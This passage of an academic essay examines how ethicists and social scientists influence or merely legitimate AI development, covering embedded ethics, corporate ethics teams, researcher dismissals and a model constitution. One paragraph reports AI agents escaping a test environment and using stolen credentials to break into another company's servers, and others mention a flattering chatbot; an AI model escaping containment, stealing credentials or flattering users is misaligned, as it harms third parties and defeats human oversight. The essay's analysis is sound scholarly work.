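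The two journalists spoke to a few students, who may not have been typical, but their articles suggest one reason the pilot's ratings were so high. Only about 50 of nearly 200 enrolled students came to the session Lattman attended. A survey after class reaches only the students who turned up, and they are probably the ones most interested in ethics.

Some of the complaints support the programme's own advice, since Grosz and colleagues had said that assignments should count and professors should take part. But philosophers cannot make professors do either. Kopec told Wang that the programme needed professors' help and that professors had little time. At Northeastern, Kopec and colleagues had argued that a programme could succeed largely without such help, because some of their modules had involved only minimal consultation. But they did not compare these modules with ones that professors had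 helped to design, so their study does not show how much difference the extra help makes.

According to *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024), a module taught by a visiting philosopher can give the impression that ethics is outside an engineer's responsibility. An engineering professor would avoid this but would first have to learn a good deal of philosophy.

Basl and colleagues, from the Harvard and Northeastern teams, argued for the model in 2025. They say that medicine, law and aviation have established norms and policies to guide practitioners, while most of computing has nothing equivalent. Graduates will therefore face questions that no professional code has settled, such as which measure of fairness to use, and will need practice in reasoning about them. Modules also fit into crowded degrees and can reach far more students than philosophers could teach in separate courses.

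This is a good argument for modules when the alternative is no ethics teaching. Basl and colleagues wrote the post for other philosophers, and much of it is about what philosophy departments could gain, including grants, permanent jobs and a joint degree at Northeastern with more than 200 students. The growth of these programmes is evidence that computer science departments want them, but not much evidence about what their graduates do.

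### An ethicist at the workbench

McLennan and colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Munich, doubt that teaching is enough. They argue that applying ethical principles to real cases takes intensive study, so it is unrealistic to expect better courses to equip every developer to do it. They propose placing an ethicist in the development team from the first plans to the final tests.

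McLennan and colleagues are mainly concerned with medical AI. Ethics committees often assess a medical system only when its developers want to test it on patients, after many of the important design decisions have been made. An embedded ethicist could raise problems earlier. Ideally the ethicist is a full member of the team, but a cheaper arrangement is for an ethicist who works elsewhere to join the team's regular meetings. They insist on regular contact because developers who call an ethicist only when they notice a problem will get no help with the problems they overlook.

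The ethicist explains the issues and offers the team a choice of defensible options, stating which ethical theory each analysis relies on and why that theory suits the project. The questions can be as fundamental as what a device's goals are and who will benefit from it, two examples that McLennan and colleagues give. They also say that ethicists should not assume that technology is the best answer to a social need.

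Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2024), in *Embedded Ethics in Practice*, describe how the Munich groups put the proposal to work in seven health-AI projects after 2019. They recommend nine methods, which serve four purposes:

- To understand the project, embedded researchers analyse who has a stake in it, review the literature, observe their colleagues at work and interview them about the values behind it.
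- To bring in other people's views, they hold focus groups and interview patients and others whom the technology may affect.
- To find unfairness in the data, they carry out bias analyses.
- To feed the results back, they run workshops with the team and write joint publications with engineers and doctors.

Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time post for the whole of a project, but acknowledge that many projects cannot afford it. Unlike most ELSI scholars, the Munich researchers work alongside the people whose decisions they study.

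### Looking for a decision that changed

The Geriatronics initiative, which develops robots to help older people live independently, used several of these methods. Embedded researchers first interviewed engineers about their work and how they understood healthcare. They found that this understanding influenced which robots the engineers imagined and designed. The researchers then showed nursing students scenarios based on the systems under development. The students had no experience with robots but suggested practical uses for them that the research team had not considered.

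The project then held workshops for nurses and engineers. In one, mixed groups built a care robot out of Lego and explained the values it represented. In a shared framework for responsible robotics, the participants then called for early attention to ethics and for values such as compassion and autonomy. Willem and colleagues say that this framework guided the project's later work, but they name no robot feature that changed because of it. Separately, engineers, lawyers and social scientists worked out design requirements for a device that records data from a humanoid care robot. Their work affected the technology more directly, although it added a component rather than revising an existing plan.

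A smaller project, METHAD, comes closest to an example of a changed design. An ethicist, a doctor and two software engineers built an algorithm to advise on moral dilemmas in hospitals, such as whether to go ahead with a treatment. Users can enter only information that the interface has a field for, so the algorithm cannot take into account anything the developers forget. The team looked for variables they might have missed, and included the patient's expected quality of life after treatment as well as life expectancy. Without quality of life, the algorithm could not distinguish six extra months in good health from six in severe pain.

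Here an ethical argument clearly supported a technical decision. But Willem and colleagues do not say that an earlier version lacked the variable, so we cannot tell whether the ethicist changed anyone's mind. METHAD was also an unusual project, because a team building a machine to give ethical advice would struggle to start without an ethicist.

In other projects the results were findings or documents. Embedded researchers in a dermatology and radiology project ran workshops on what its models were for and where they might fail. The discussions informed the limitations section of a joint paper on classifying skin lesions. The team also attached a "model card" to the paper, a standard summary of a model's intended uses and performance. The card may help later developers avoid misusing the model, but as far as the account shows, the model itself did not change. In a project on chest X-rays,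 a bias analysis gave the engineers a specific fault to correct. It found that the accuracy gap between men and women was wider among older patients, which particularly disadvantaged older women.

Willem and colleagues wrote a guide to methods and did not set out to measure influence, so the lack of reported design changes is weak evidence that designs stayed the same. Fisher's studies still provide better evidence of influence, because they recorded what particular scientists did before and after the conversations. The Munich researchers could do something similar by recording a team's plans before each workshop and again some months later.

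### Advice without authority

McLennan and colleagues write that their model "eschews efforts at governing technological development". They contrast it with responsible research and innovation, an earlier approach that also considers the effects of new technologies at an early stage but aims to improve how institutions govern them. They believe that ethicists must give up this aim if they want open discussion and real collaboration.

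An engineer may admit doubts about a data set to an ethicist who cannot halt the project, but hide them from one who can. But an ethicist without that power has only persuasion, which is least likely to work when the better design costs more or delays the product.

McLennan and colleagues expect some developers to ignore ethical considerations that conflict with commercial incentives. They think regulation, certification or other enforcement will sometimes be necessary to keep embedded ethics from turning into ethics washing, the display of ethical activity to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. They therefore want someone other than the embedded ethicist to govern AI development. This depends on a capable regulator, and in 2022 they found that medical AI still had little specific regulation.

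McLennan and colleagues describe two ways for a team with an ethicist to make decisions. In the first, which follows clinical ethics, the ethicist advises and the lead developer remains responsible, much as a doctor does after consulting a hospital's ethicist. In the second, team members share decisions more equally. They do not choose between these models, but they want each team to decide at the start which one it will use and to agree on a procedure for handling disagreements.

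The second model fits awkwardly with the refusal to govern, since an ethicist with an equal say in what the team builds is helping to govern it. The first model avoids this inconsistency but leaves the ethicist dependent on the lead developer's goodwill. McLennan and colleagues warn that ethicists will often work amid large differences in power, especially when investors have put a lot of money into a product. Managers may then make vital decisions without properly considering the ethical issues, or in a way that lets them avoid responsibility. McLennan and colleagues cite the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as an example of extreme differences in power.

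Outsiders may find it hard to learn what happened in such a case, because an embedded ethicist must keep the team's secrets. McLennan and colleagues suggest that teams publish as much as confidentiality allows about how they handled ethical issues, including disagreements and unresolved questions. Doing this routinely would also provide some of the missing evidence about changed decisions.

### The risks of closeness

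An ethicist who works closely with a team may come to share its view of what matters. Bak, Hartman and colleagues (2025) discuss this risk in *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, based on their work in 4D PICTURE, a European project that develops tools to help patients with breast cancer, prostate cancer or melanoma choose between treatments. The project's ethicists reviewed its plans with the other researchers and identified 13 ethical challenges.

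Some of these challenges are easy to miss from a distance. Bak and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts patients' quality of life after a stroke. Adding patients' postcodes might make the predictions more accurate, because people in poorer neighbourhoods tend to fare worse. A health service could use such a model to direct more care to those neighbourhoods, or to decide that treating their residents is not cost-effective, which would add to the residents' existing disadvantage. Whether to include the postcode depends on what the model is for, so a general principle of fairness does not settle the question.

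A tool's layout can raise similar questions. For some slow-growing prostate cancers, monitoring the tumour is a good alternative to immediate treatment, but doctors tend to prefer action. If a chart shows monitoring as one option beside several treatments, patients may give it less attention than it deserves. Bak and colleagues suggest that designers might first present the choice between monitoring and treatment, then the choice among treatments. An ethicist can influence this design decision by helping to draw the chart, but may be too late if they only review the finished product.

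But Bak and colleagues fear that this closeness can leave no room for more fundamental questions. Their example is the growing influence of large technology companies on healthcare. An ethicist could help improve every tool in a project without asking whether hospitals should depend on those companies. Large European projects divide their work into "work packages". Bak and colleagues urge such projects to consider "the ethics of the ethics work package". They also propose that future projects have an outside ethicist check the embedded ethicists' list of issues.

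The 4D PICTURE ethicists added a topic that was missing from their project's original plan, the environmental cost of storing and analysing data. They held a session on it at a project meeting and asked the team for each work package to report at the next meeting on how it would deal with the issue. This suggests that embedded ethicists can raise their own questions as well as answer those set by others. However, the new topic left the project's purpose unchanged, and the other partners would have found it much harder to accept a question about whether to build the tools at all.

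*Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Bleher and Braun, 2023) compares embedded ethics with two other ways of applying ethics to AI. "Ethically aligned" approaches start from published principles, such as those of the European Union's expert group on AI, and give developers tools for applying them at each stage of their work. Value sensitive design, part of which Northeastern's modules teach, starts from the values of the people concerned and translates them into technical requirements. In embedded ethics, an ethicist who works on the project brings ethical theory to it.

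The result therefore depends heavily on who the embedded ethicist is. Bleher and Braun object that two ethicists may judge similar cases differently, and that the approach offers no criteria for deciding between them. An ethicist could manipulate the team's discussions, or go unheard in a company that puts profit first. In an earlier paper, McLennan and colleagues had asked how to judge whether an embedded ethicist had done a good job. Their later advice that ethicists should state and justify their theories is a partial answer. It allows other people to examine the ethicists' reasoning, though it will not make two ethicists agree.

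Bleher and Braun find gaps in the other approaches too. Principles can conflict, and a list of principles provides no way to choose between them. For instance, a law requiring a company to disclose its algorithm can cause it unfair economic harm. In value sensitive design, it is hard to identify everyone whose values should count and to rank values that clash. Bleher and Braun recommend that all three approaches pay more attention to people's emotions and experiences of marginalisation, to the reasons behind their principles, and to governance. The last recommendation conflicts with the Munich team's decision to stay out of governance. Because Bleher and Braun compared concepts and did not observe development teams, they can identify problems that might occur but cannot estimate how often they do.

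### Who controls the work

The four questions for classifying a project give different answers for the two practices:

| | Courses at Harvard | Teams on the Munich model |
|---|---|---|
| Who frames the problem? | Computer scientists set the course; philosopher and professor choose the module's topic together | The partners who plan the project, with the ethicist if they involve one early enough |
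| Whose standards judge the result? | Students' and professors' opinions, since nobody has measured graduates' conduct | Medical and technical standards for the system; no agreed standard for the ethicist's work |
| Who can stop or redirect the work? | The professor can decline a module, but the philosopher cannot change the course | The lead developer, or the whole team if it shares decisions |
| Can each field be changed by the other? | To some extent: professors learn some ethics and philosophers find new research topics | Yes, if the team revises its design and the ethicist learns from the project |

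Harvard's modules are mainly in the service mode, although philosophers and professors design the best of them as partners. The philosophers' teaching can be more radical than this role suggests, because they encourage students to ask whether to build a technology at all. But a department can host such lessons for years without changing its other teaching.

The Munich projects vary more. METHAD was close to the integrative mode, because the ethicist and doctor helped choose the moral framework and the variables that the engineers' model depended on. Willem and colleagues report that technical collaborators in other projects often wanted the embedded researchers to act as an ethics board and judge whether the research was acceptable, which would be a service role. The embedded researchers accepted some of these tasks but considered their own analysis of the technology's social and ethical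 effects more important.

None of the seven projects was clearly in the agonistic mode. McLennan and colleagues allow an ethicist to question the purpose of a device, but the lead developer may hear the objection and continue anyway. They want each team to agree at the start on a procedure for handling disagreements, which would show whether an objection to the project's purpose can delay a decision or is only recorded in the minutes.

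## The argument that non-technical fields legitimate decisions they do not shape

An objection that a team records in its minutes and then ignores can still be useful to the team's employer, which can truthfully tell customers and regulators that it consulted an ethicist. Critics of AI companies have built a general charge on this possibility. Legitimation means making a decision or organisation appear justified to outsiders, whether or not it is, and the charge is that ethicists and social scientists legitimate engineering decisions they do not shape. Step by step, the argument runs:

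1. Organisations that build AI bring in ethicists and social scientists.
2. These people cannot change the main decisions.
3. Their presence makes outsiders trust the organisation more.
4. That trust weakens the pressure for regulation or restraint.

The conclusion is that their inclusion serves the organisation more than the public.

An ethicist's work can bring a company trust it has not earned, even though the ethicist may work hard and the manager may mean well. Ethics washing is a narrower accusation because it concerns what a company does for show. Green (2021), in the introduction to the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, says companies do it to blunt criticism and fend off new laws.

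### Whom the companies hired

Technology companies took up ethics quickly in the late 2010s, after scandals over election disinformation, biased algorithms and the misuse of Facebook users' data. Green cites a count of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, two from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Microsoft, Google, Facebook and others also set up ethics teams or advisory boards.

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, call the people who took these jobs "ethics owners", because companies say that an employee "owns" a task they are responsible for. They interviewed 17 people who had this responsibility or had taken it on as a personal mission, all at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Nearly all named outside pressure as a main reason their roles existed.

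But most of the 17 had strong backgrounds in computer science. A few had degrees in business or social science, and one had a background in the humanities. So a company can put someone in charge of ethics without bringing in another discipline. Metcalf and colleagues connect this with the industry's belief in its own meritocracy, which holds that people talented enough to build the technology can also judge its ethics. If so, the argument's first premise is partly backwards, since some companies have sought legitimacy by giving engineers ethical duties and leaving out philosophers and sociologists.

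Companies have also cut ethics bodies. Google dissolved an outside AI ethics board in April 2019, and Microsoft disbanded its Ethics and Society team in March 2023. A company that thought such groups protected it from regulators at little cost would have had good reason to keep them.

### What ethics staff can change

The best evidence on the power of ethics staff comes from Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, whose training ranged from software engineering to the humanities. They call what they found "decoupling", a term from the sociology of organisations. Decoupling occurs when an organisation adopts a policy under outside pressure but does not follow it in daily practice, or follows it in ways that do little to achieve its purpose. For instance, a company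 might require a fairness check before every launch but never find out whether its products had become fairer.

Engineers and product managers were mostly friendly to the ethics workers and said they wanted to help. But senior managers set launch dates and rewarded teams for meeting them. A former ethics worker said that no vice-president would defend the team for "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when a serious objection meant rushed changes or a delay.

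Managers made this worse by judging teams on measures such as revenue and monthly users, so ethics workers had to show that a safeguard would pay for itself. One doctoral student, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for proof that leaving the platform alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, but never saw evidence that strong. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships ethics workers relied on, and the same intern had three managers in three months.

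Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of an ethics or responsible AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it is hard to see how a team can influence products if the product managers do not know it exists. Ali and colleagues cite similar evidence from a survey of people who audit algorithms, 80% of whom had made recommendations that the audited organisations did not carry out.

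However, ethics workers who joined a project while colleagues were still working out the idea said that their suggestions could shape its direction. A few interviewees said their companies required product teams to assess a product's likely impact at the start and a committee to approve any "sensitive use". Ali and colleagues reject ethics washing as too simple an explanation. They argue that ethics workers do win changes, but inconsistently, because success depends on whom they know and how well they persuade.

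The need to persuade product teams also affects what ethics workers ask for. One interviewee almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with these teams, and told them instead, "I'm here to help you make a better product." The interviewee was using the service mode as a tactic, which probably works for any change that does improve the product. But several interviewees had also encountered problems where the right answer was to leave AI out of the feature entirely, and an ethics worker would have difficulty presenting that as an improvement to the same feature.

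Metcalf and colleagues worry about this second kind of problem. They think ethics owners absorb the industry's assumptions that talented people can solve social problems with technology and that the market will reward the best solutions. Ethics then becomes a set of checklists and software tools, and completing a checklist can make it seem that a company has finished with ethics. One engineer they interviewed admitted that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

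Metcalf and colleagues point out that this is particularly hard for outsiders to judge. Companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so an ethics team's greatest successes are the least visible. Interviews do not fully solve the problem. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who did talk may have been unusually frustrated or worked at more open companies.

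The premise is therefore true in the sense that ethics staff usually cannot block or delay a launch on their own authority, but they still have some effect on what companies build. Three cases from large AI developers show other limits on their power, and one also shows an unusual kind of influence.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

In December 2020 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, left the company after a dispute about a paper. She had written it with colleagues and the linguist Emily Bender, and it described risks of large language models. Google's managers asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. Gebru set conditions for agreeing, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and offered to discuss a leaving date if Google refused. Google refused and told her it accepted her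 resignation with immediate effect.

Gebru says Google fired her, while Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said she had resigned. Dean also said that the team had submitted the paper too late for proper internal review and that the paper ignored recent research on making such models more efficient and less biased.

Both sides of the dispute accept that Google's managers could tell its own ethics researchers to withdraw a paper on a technology central to its business, which matters more to the legitimation argument than their disagreement over whether Gebru resigned. The paper appeared the following year anyway and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. Gebru influenced the public debate, partly because the dispute drew attention to the paper, but she had no comparable influence over Google's decision to keep developing the models.

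Gebru's training was technical, so her case does not show engineers ignoring a discipline they did not understand. Many of the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed instead cited it as evidence that people from marginalised groups take the greatest risks in these jobs, because experience of discrimination makes them more likely to speak up.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 raises the question of subordination more directly. In July, a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, to investigate. Two of the dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked on the investigation, Korbak as METR's technical contact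 at OpenAI. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). The company said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It gave no details in public, but told the reporter Emily Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or the Hugging Face incident (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

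The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Their accounts differ from one another:

- Korbak reported being told, in a meeting and never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The letter replies that OpenAI was still writing its rules for such an investigation while it was under way, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
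- Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI models "monitorable", which means that people can follow a model's written reasoning well enough to notice dangerous plans. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.
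- Wang was told that the reason was access to an executive's email. The letter explains that the executive had given her access for recruiting, that the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.

The three also denied leaking information to a news site about how hard it had become to monitor OpenAI's newest models.

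Outsiders cannot decide between these versions, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers are defending their own conduct. A company with dangerous technology has good reasons to control information about it. Wang's stated offence also had no obvious connection with criticising the company, so the three dismissals may not have shared a single motive. But if the rules were as unsettled as the letter describes, it is hard to see how employees could have known what was allowed. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would be a reasonable request whichever account is true.

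None of the three came to OpenAI as an outsider to AI research. Korbak's doctorate was on using reinforcement learning to align language models, and Balesni had studied misalignment at another AI safety organisation. Their expertise did not protect them, just as Gebru's had not protected her. This suggests that what critics see as subordination to engineering may often be subordination to the employer. Barry, Born and Weszkalnys described relations between disciplines, but a company's managers can dismiss people from any discipline, including a philosopher who has won complete equality with the engineers.

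### A constitution for a chatbot

The claim that non-technical people cannot shape AI systems looks weakest at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training that describes how the models should behave. Its main author was Amanda Askell, the philosopher who, with Geoffrey Irving, had called for experiments on human judgement in 2019. The constitution replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally put safety first, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it.

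A philosopher's argument thus became training material, and there is some evidence that such material works. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported experiments on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the model's score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits.

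The comparison suggests that reasons carry over to new situations better than drilled examples do, and philosophers are trained to give reasons. It does not show how much the philosophers contributed, because nobody compared their text with one written by engineers alone. Anthropic also ran the experiments itself. But the experiments show much more directly than any interview with ethics staff could whether a normative text can change what an AI system does.

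Whether this amounts to influence over the main decisions depends on which decisions count as main. How a product behaves is a large part of what the company builds when people talk to that product. Someone who decides how Claude should answer a user in distress affects users more than most of the engineers who work on it do. The Human Genome Project's ethicists never had a say over anything as central to the project.

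The people who write a model's constitution decide how it should act once it exists. Others decide whether to train a more powerful model, when to release it and to whom to sell it. Claude's constitution acknowledges this gap, stating that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. Anthropic published that judgement and kept building, arguing that powerful AI is coming in any case and that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. One can accept or reject that bet without considering how Claude behaves.

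Shaping a model's conduct is therefore real influence, but it doesn't give anyone a share in the decision to build the model. The two can even conflict. A well-behaved model deserves more trust than a badly behaved one, but its good behaviour also makes it easier for a company to justify building the next model. If the constitution succeeds, it will give the company legitimacy because the people who wrote it had influence. This case shows that influence and legitimation can occur together, although the legitimation argument treats them as alternatives.

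### Do ethicists make a company look trustworthy?

The evidence that ethics activity raises trust is thin and mixed, though critics often assume that it does. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) includes survey data on how much Americans trusted various organisations to develop or manage AI in the public's interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that Amazon, Facebook, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded to promote good practice, averaged 1.35. Google averaged 1.20, Apple 1.19 and Facebook 0.78.

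The Partnership, a coalition that Facebook helped to found, was trusted more than Facebook, as the legitimation argument would predict. But none of the four organisations reached 2, the score for "a fair amount" of trust. The questions about the organisations were also not worded identically, and many respondents may have known nothing about the Partnership except its pleasant name. The survey could not show whether Facebook's membership made people trust Facebook more.

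A company's ethics work can also backfire. According to *Trust in AI* (2024), a research review, people may trust a company less if they think it is only pretending to follow ethical guidelines. Google's outside ethics board lasted little more than a week in 2019 because employees and others protested one member's appointment. Companies that appoint ethicists also risk having them leave and explain why. Gebru's departure probably hurt Google's reputation more than her team had helped it.

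A randomized experiment could provide stronger evidence than any of this. Researchers could describe the same chatbot company to randomly assigned groups, telling one group that the company employs philosophers, another that it employs philosophers who can delay a launch, and a third neither. If mentioning philosophers alone raised trust as much as mentioning their power to delay a launch, the argument's third premise would have strong support. If only the power to delay raised trust, companies would have a reason to grant it. The groups should include regulators and legislators as well as the general public, because the trust of these officials matters most for the next step of the argument.

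### Does trust hold off regulation?

Metcalf and colleagues found that speakers at Silicon Valley ethics events routinely presented ethics as the self-regulation companies needed to prevent more government regulation. Some critics go much further. Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, calls both algorithmic fairness and value alignment ethics washing, a distraction that lets technology giants avoid the law. In Tafani's view, companies turn political issues into technical ones and collective issues into the duties of individuals.

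Tafani identifies a real danger, which the earlier examples illustrate. Once a company defines flattery as a fault in its chatbot's answers, it can offer a better test as the solution, and the public may stop asking whether the company should profit from keeping lonely people talking. However, Tafani's claim that alignment *cannot* be anything else is too strong. It depends on the premise that artificial general intelligence does not exist, but current models already do harm that alignment research addresses, as the flattering chatbot did.

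Evidence that companies hoped to avoid strict regulation does not show that their ethics programmes weakened or delayed it. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, after a decade in which companies had published principles and appointed ethicists. The law might have been stricter or come sooner without these efforts, but no one can observe what would have happened. To support the fourth premise, researchers would need to show that particular legislators relied on a company's ethics programme when they weakened or dropped a rule. Records of lobbying and legislative debates might contain such evidence.

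The people companies hire often support regulation or restraint. The ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed agreed that regulation would make their managers take ethics more seriously, especially if it came with fines, although some feared clumsy rules. A clear legal standard would also have helped them answer engineers who asked what score made a model fair. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which was based on the term "pacing" that Wang had coined. Staff who understand a technology and publicly say it needs restraint are unlikely to help their company avoid regulation.

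*Trust in AI* describes the view that the public will trust AI only when some authority makes companies take their ethical responsibilities seriously and checks how they interpret them. On this view, a company that wanted lasting trust would have to accept regulation and could not rely on an ethics team instead.

### What the charge of ethics washing leaves out

*From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) argues that ethics is more than a public relations device. Bietti, a legal scholar, agrees that technology companies practise ethics washing and that opponents of regulation now use "ethics" as a weapon. But critics have responded with what Bietti calls ethics bashing, which reduces moral philosophy to the boards and codes that companies have set up in its name.

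Bietti traces ethics bashing to three misunderstandings of philosophy. Some critics see it only as a communications strategy or a cover for bad behaviour. Others treat it as an alternative to political organising, as if people had to choose between the two. Still others dismiss it as an academic exercise that can't help people who face practical problems. Bietti instead describes ethics as a way of inquiring into what people should do, which can be applied to any practice, including ethics boards and self-regulation.

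The legitimation argument itself shows that Bietti is right about this. Critics who say that a company's ethics programme wrongly serves the company more than the public are making a moral claim. If they give up ethics because companies have misused it, they can no longer explain what the misuse consists of. They cannot avoid such arguments by turning to law, which is not neutral either. In the same special issue that Green introduces, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen describes law as contested, much like ethics, and as one of the causes of the industry's ethical crises.

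Bietti's defence shows that moral philosophy is worth doing, which few critics of corporate ethics boards would deny, but it does not show that a philosopher can do it well while employed by a company. Green asks the more useful question of who gets to define ethics in a particular organisation and what effects it has there. A philosopher who is free to ask anything in a seminar may find that their employer counts only the questions that fit into a launch review as "ethics".

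In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, the philosopher Edward Harcourt (2026) argues that criticism of AI can be a way of hiding our own responsibility for the values and behaviour that AI systems embody. This applies to flattery up to a point, since Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred it, but users do not choose the training data or reward signals.

### When seeking legitimacy is proper

Some advocates of interdisciplinary work openly say that it brings legitimacy. In 2025, 16 researchers in Australia, from AI and from the humanities, social and economic sciences, published four reasons for bringing the non-technical fields into AI development: to enhance the social legitimacy of AI projects, ensure that the projects have a meaningful impact, strengthen their credibility, and build the capabilities of everyone involved. Two of these reasons, legitimacy and credibility, concern how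 other people regard a project, so a suspicious reader might take the list as an admission that these fields are included partly for appearances.

That reading would be unfair, because "legitimacy" can mean either that people accept a project or that they have good reason to accept it. A hospital that plans to use an AI system should want its patients' acceptance, and if it asks them what they fear and changes the system in response, it gives them some reason to accept it. The group says it aims for technology that is both advanced and meets society's needs, which is legitimacy in the second sense. Researchers who did not care about legitimacy would be more worrying, since they would see no need to justify their work to the people it affects.

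Seeking legitimacy through consultation is improper when the people consulted could not have made any difference. Suppose a company has already decided to release a companion chatbot for teenagers, and then hires a sociologist to interview parents. If the interviews could lead the company to postpone, redesign or drop the product, it may fairly cite them in its defence. If they could affect only the wording of the advertisements, it is misleading to cite them as evidence that the product is acceptable, however courteously the parents were heard.

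The company should also not claim that the specialists examined more than they did. A philosopher who helped write a chatbot's rules on medical advice has said nothing about whether the chatbot should exist, but a company that names the philosopher when announcing the whole product invites people to think otherwise. The human-washing that Bo and colleagues warn about is similar, because the presence of participants suggests that researchers have tested something they have not. Specialists could guard against this by stating publicly which decisions they advised on and which the company had already made.

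### Telling influence from legitimation

Changed decisions are the most direct evidence of influence. A company could keep a before-and-after record of its plans, as Fisher did of laboratory decisions. A change that made the company spend money, lose time or give up a feature its managers wanted is much better evidence than a small improvement it would have been glad to make anyway, since a company can collect dozens of those. The record should also include products that the company abandoned, which it could describe without giving away trade secrets.

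The company produces such a record, so the right to publish matters as a check on it. Gebru's managers could ask her to withdraw a paper, and Korbak and Balesni worked under rules on outside contact that they and OpenAI now describe differently. A contract could set these limits in advance. For example, it might give the employer thirty days to identify confidential material in a manuscript, let an outside referee settle disputes over confidentiality, and leave the conclusions to the researcher. This would protect the employer's secrets and give readers more reason to believe a favourable report, because they would know the researcher could have published an unfavourable one.

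The power to delay a release would best address the complaint of the ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study, whose concerns usually came second to launch dates. Many of them envied colleagues in privacy and security, whose checks are already a normal part of releasing a product. The power to delay is weaker than a veto and would fit either of the decision models that McLennan and colleagues describe, because a lead developer who has the final say can still agree to wait for an ethicist's advice. Engineers might become less candid with an ethicist who could delay their work, as the Munich group feared, so a company might give the power to a committee and keep the embedded ethicist as an adviser.

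Even a short delay could have helped with the flattering chatbot that OpenAI released in April 2025. If the expert testers who felt uneasy about it had been able to hold the release for a week, the company would have had time to find out what was bothering them.

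## Agonistic collaboration on technical systems

Critics who have the power to delay a release can stop engineers for a while, but this doesn't give the engineers an alternative to build. In the agonistic mode, where work starts from disagreement with a discipline's assumptions, critics have sometimes helped to build one. Philip Agre tried this as a doctoral student in AI in the 1980s. Georgina Born, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, has tried it more recently with computer scientists who shared her doubts about how their field judges its systems.

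### Agre and the idea of planning

Agre earned his doctorate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) describes how he came to think that AI researchers misunderstood human action and why he found it so hard to build anything different.

Agre's main target was planning. In most AI research of the time, a plan was a structure of symbols that a machine drew up in advance and then carried out like a program. The idea owed a lot to a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, who held that people divide a morning into tasks such as dressing, eating breakfast and answering letters, and divide each task into smaller steps. Agre complained that researchers used "planning" in two senses, to mean a particular family of algorithms when they described programs and whatever made behaviour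 orderly when they described people. As a result, anyone who denied that people live by plans in the narrow sense seemed to be saying that human behaviour had no orderly cause.

Before he turned to philosophy, Agre was struggling to find an original thesis topic, because every topic led him back to methods that others had already tried. He started writing down episodes from his own life in great detail, including small recurring annoyances such as cutlery sliding into the waste disposal unit while he washed the dishes. The more he recorded, the less everyday activity looked like executing plans, but he could no longer explain his ideas to his colleagues.

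Agre then turned to critics of AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman led him to Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* and to the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's ethnomethodology, the study of how people make ordinary activities orderly as they go along. At first he could read these texts only as specifications for a mechanism, and they made no sense to him. They became useful once he read them as descriptions of everyday experience. He concluded that AI research should start from routine dealings with a familiar world instead of from problem-solving inside a mind.

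Two programs came out of this. RA moved toy blocks around in a simulated world. It recomputed what to do at each moment, as fast as it could, whereas a conventional program would have made a plan and then carried it out. Agre's fellow student David Chapman wrote the other program, Pengi, with some help from Agre. Pengi played a video game in a similar way and had a more realistic model of vision.

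Researchers widely cited the 1987 paper on Pengi, and its style of research became an accepted approach within AI. But Agre thinks the paper was popular partly because of the US military's new interest in autonomous battlefield robots. The citations therefore do not show how many of his colleagues accepted the criticism behind the program.

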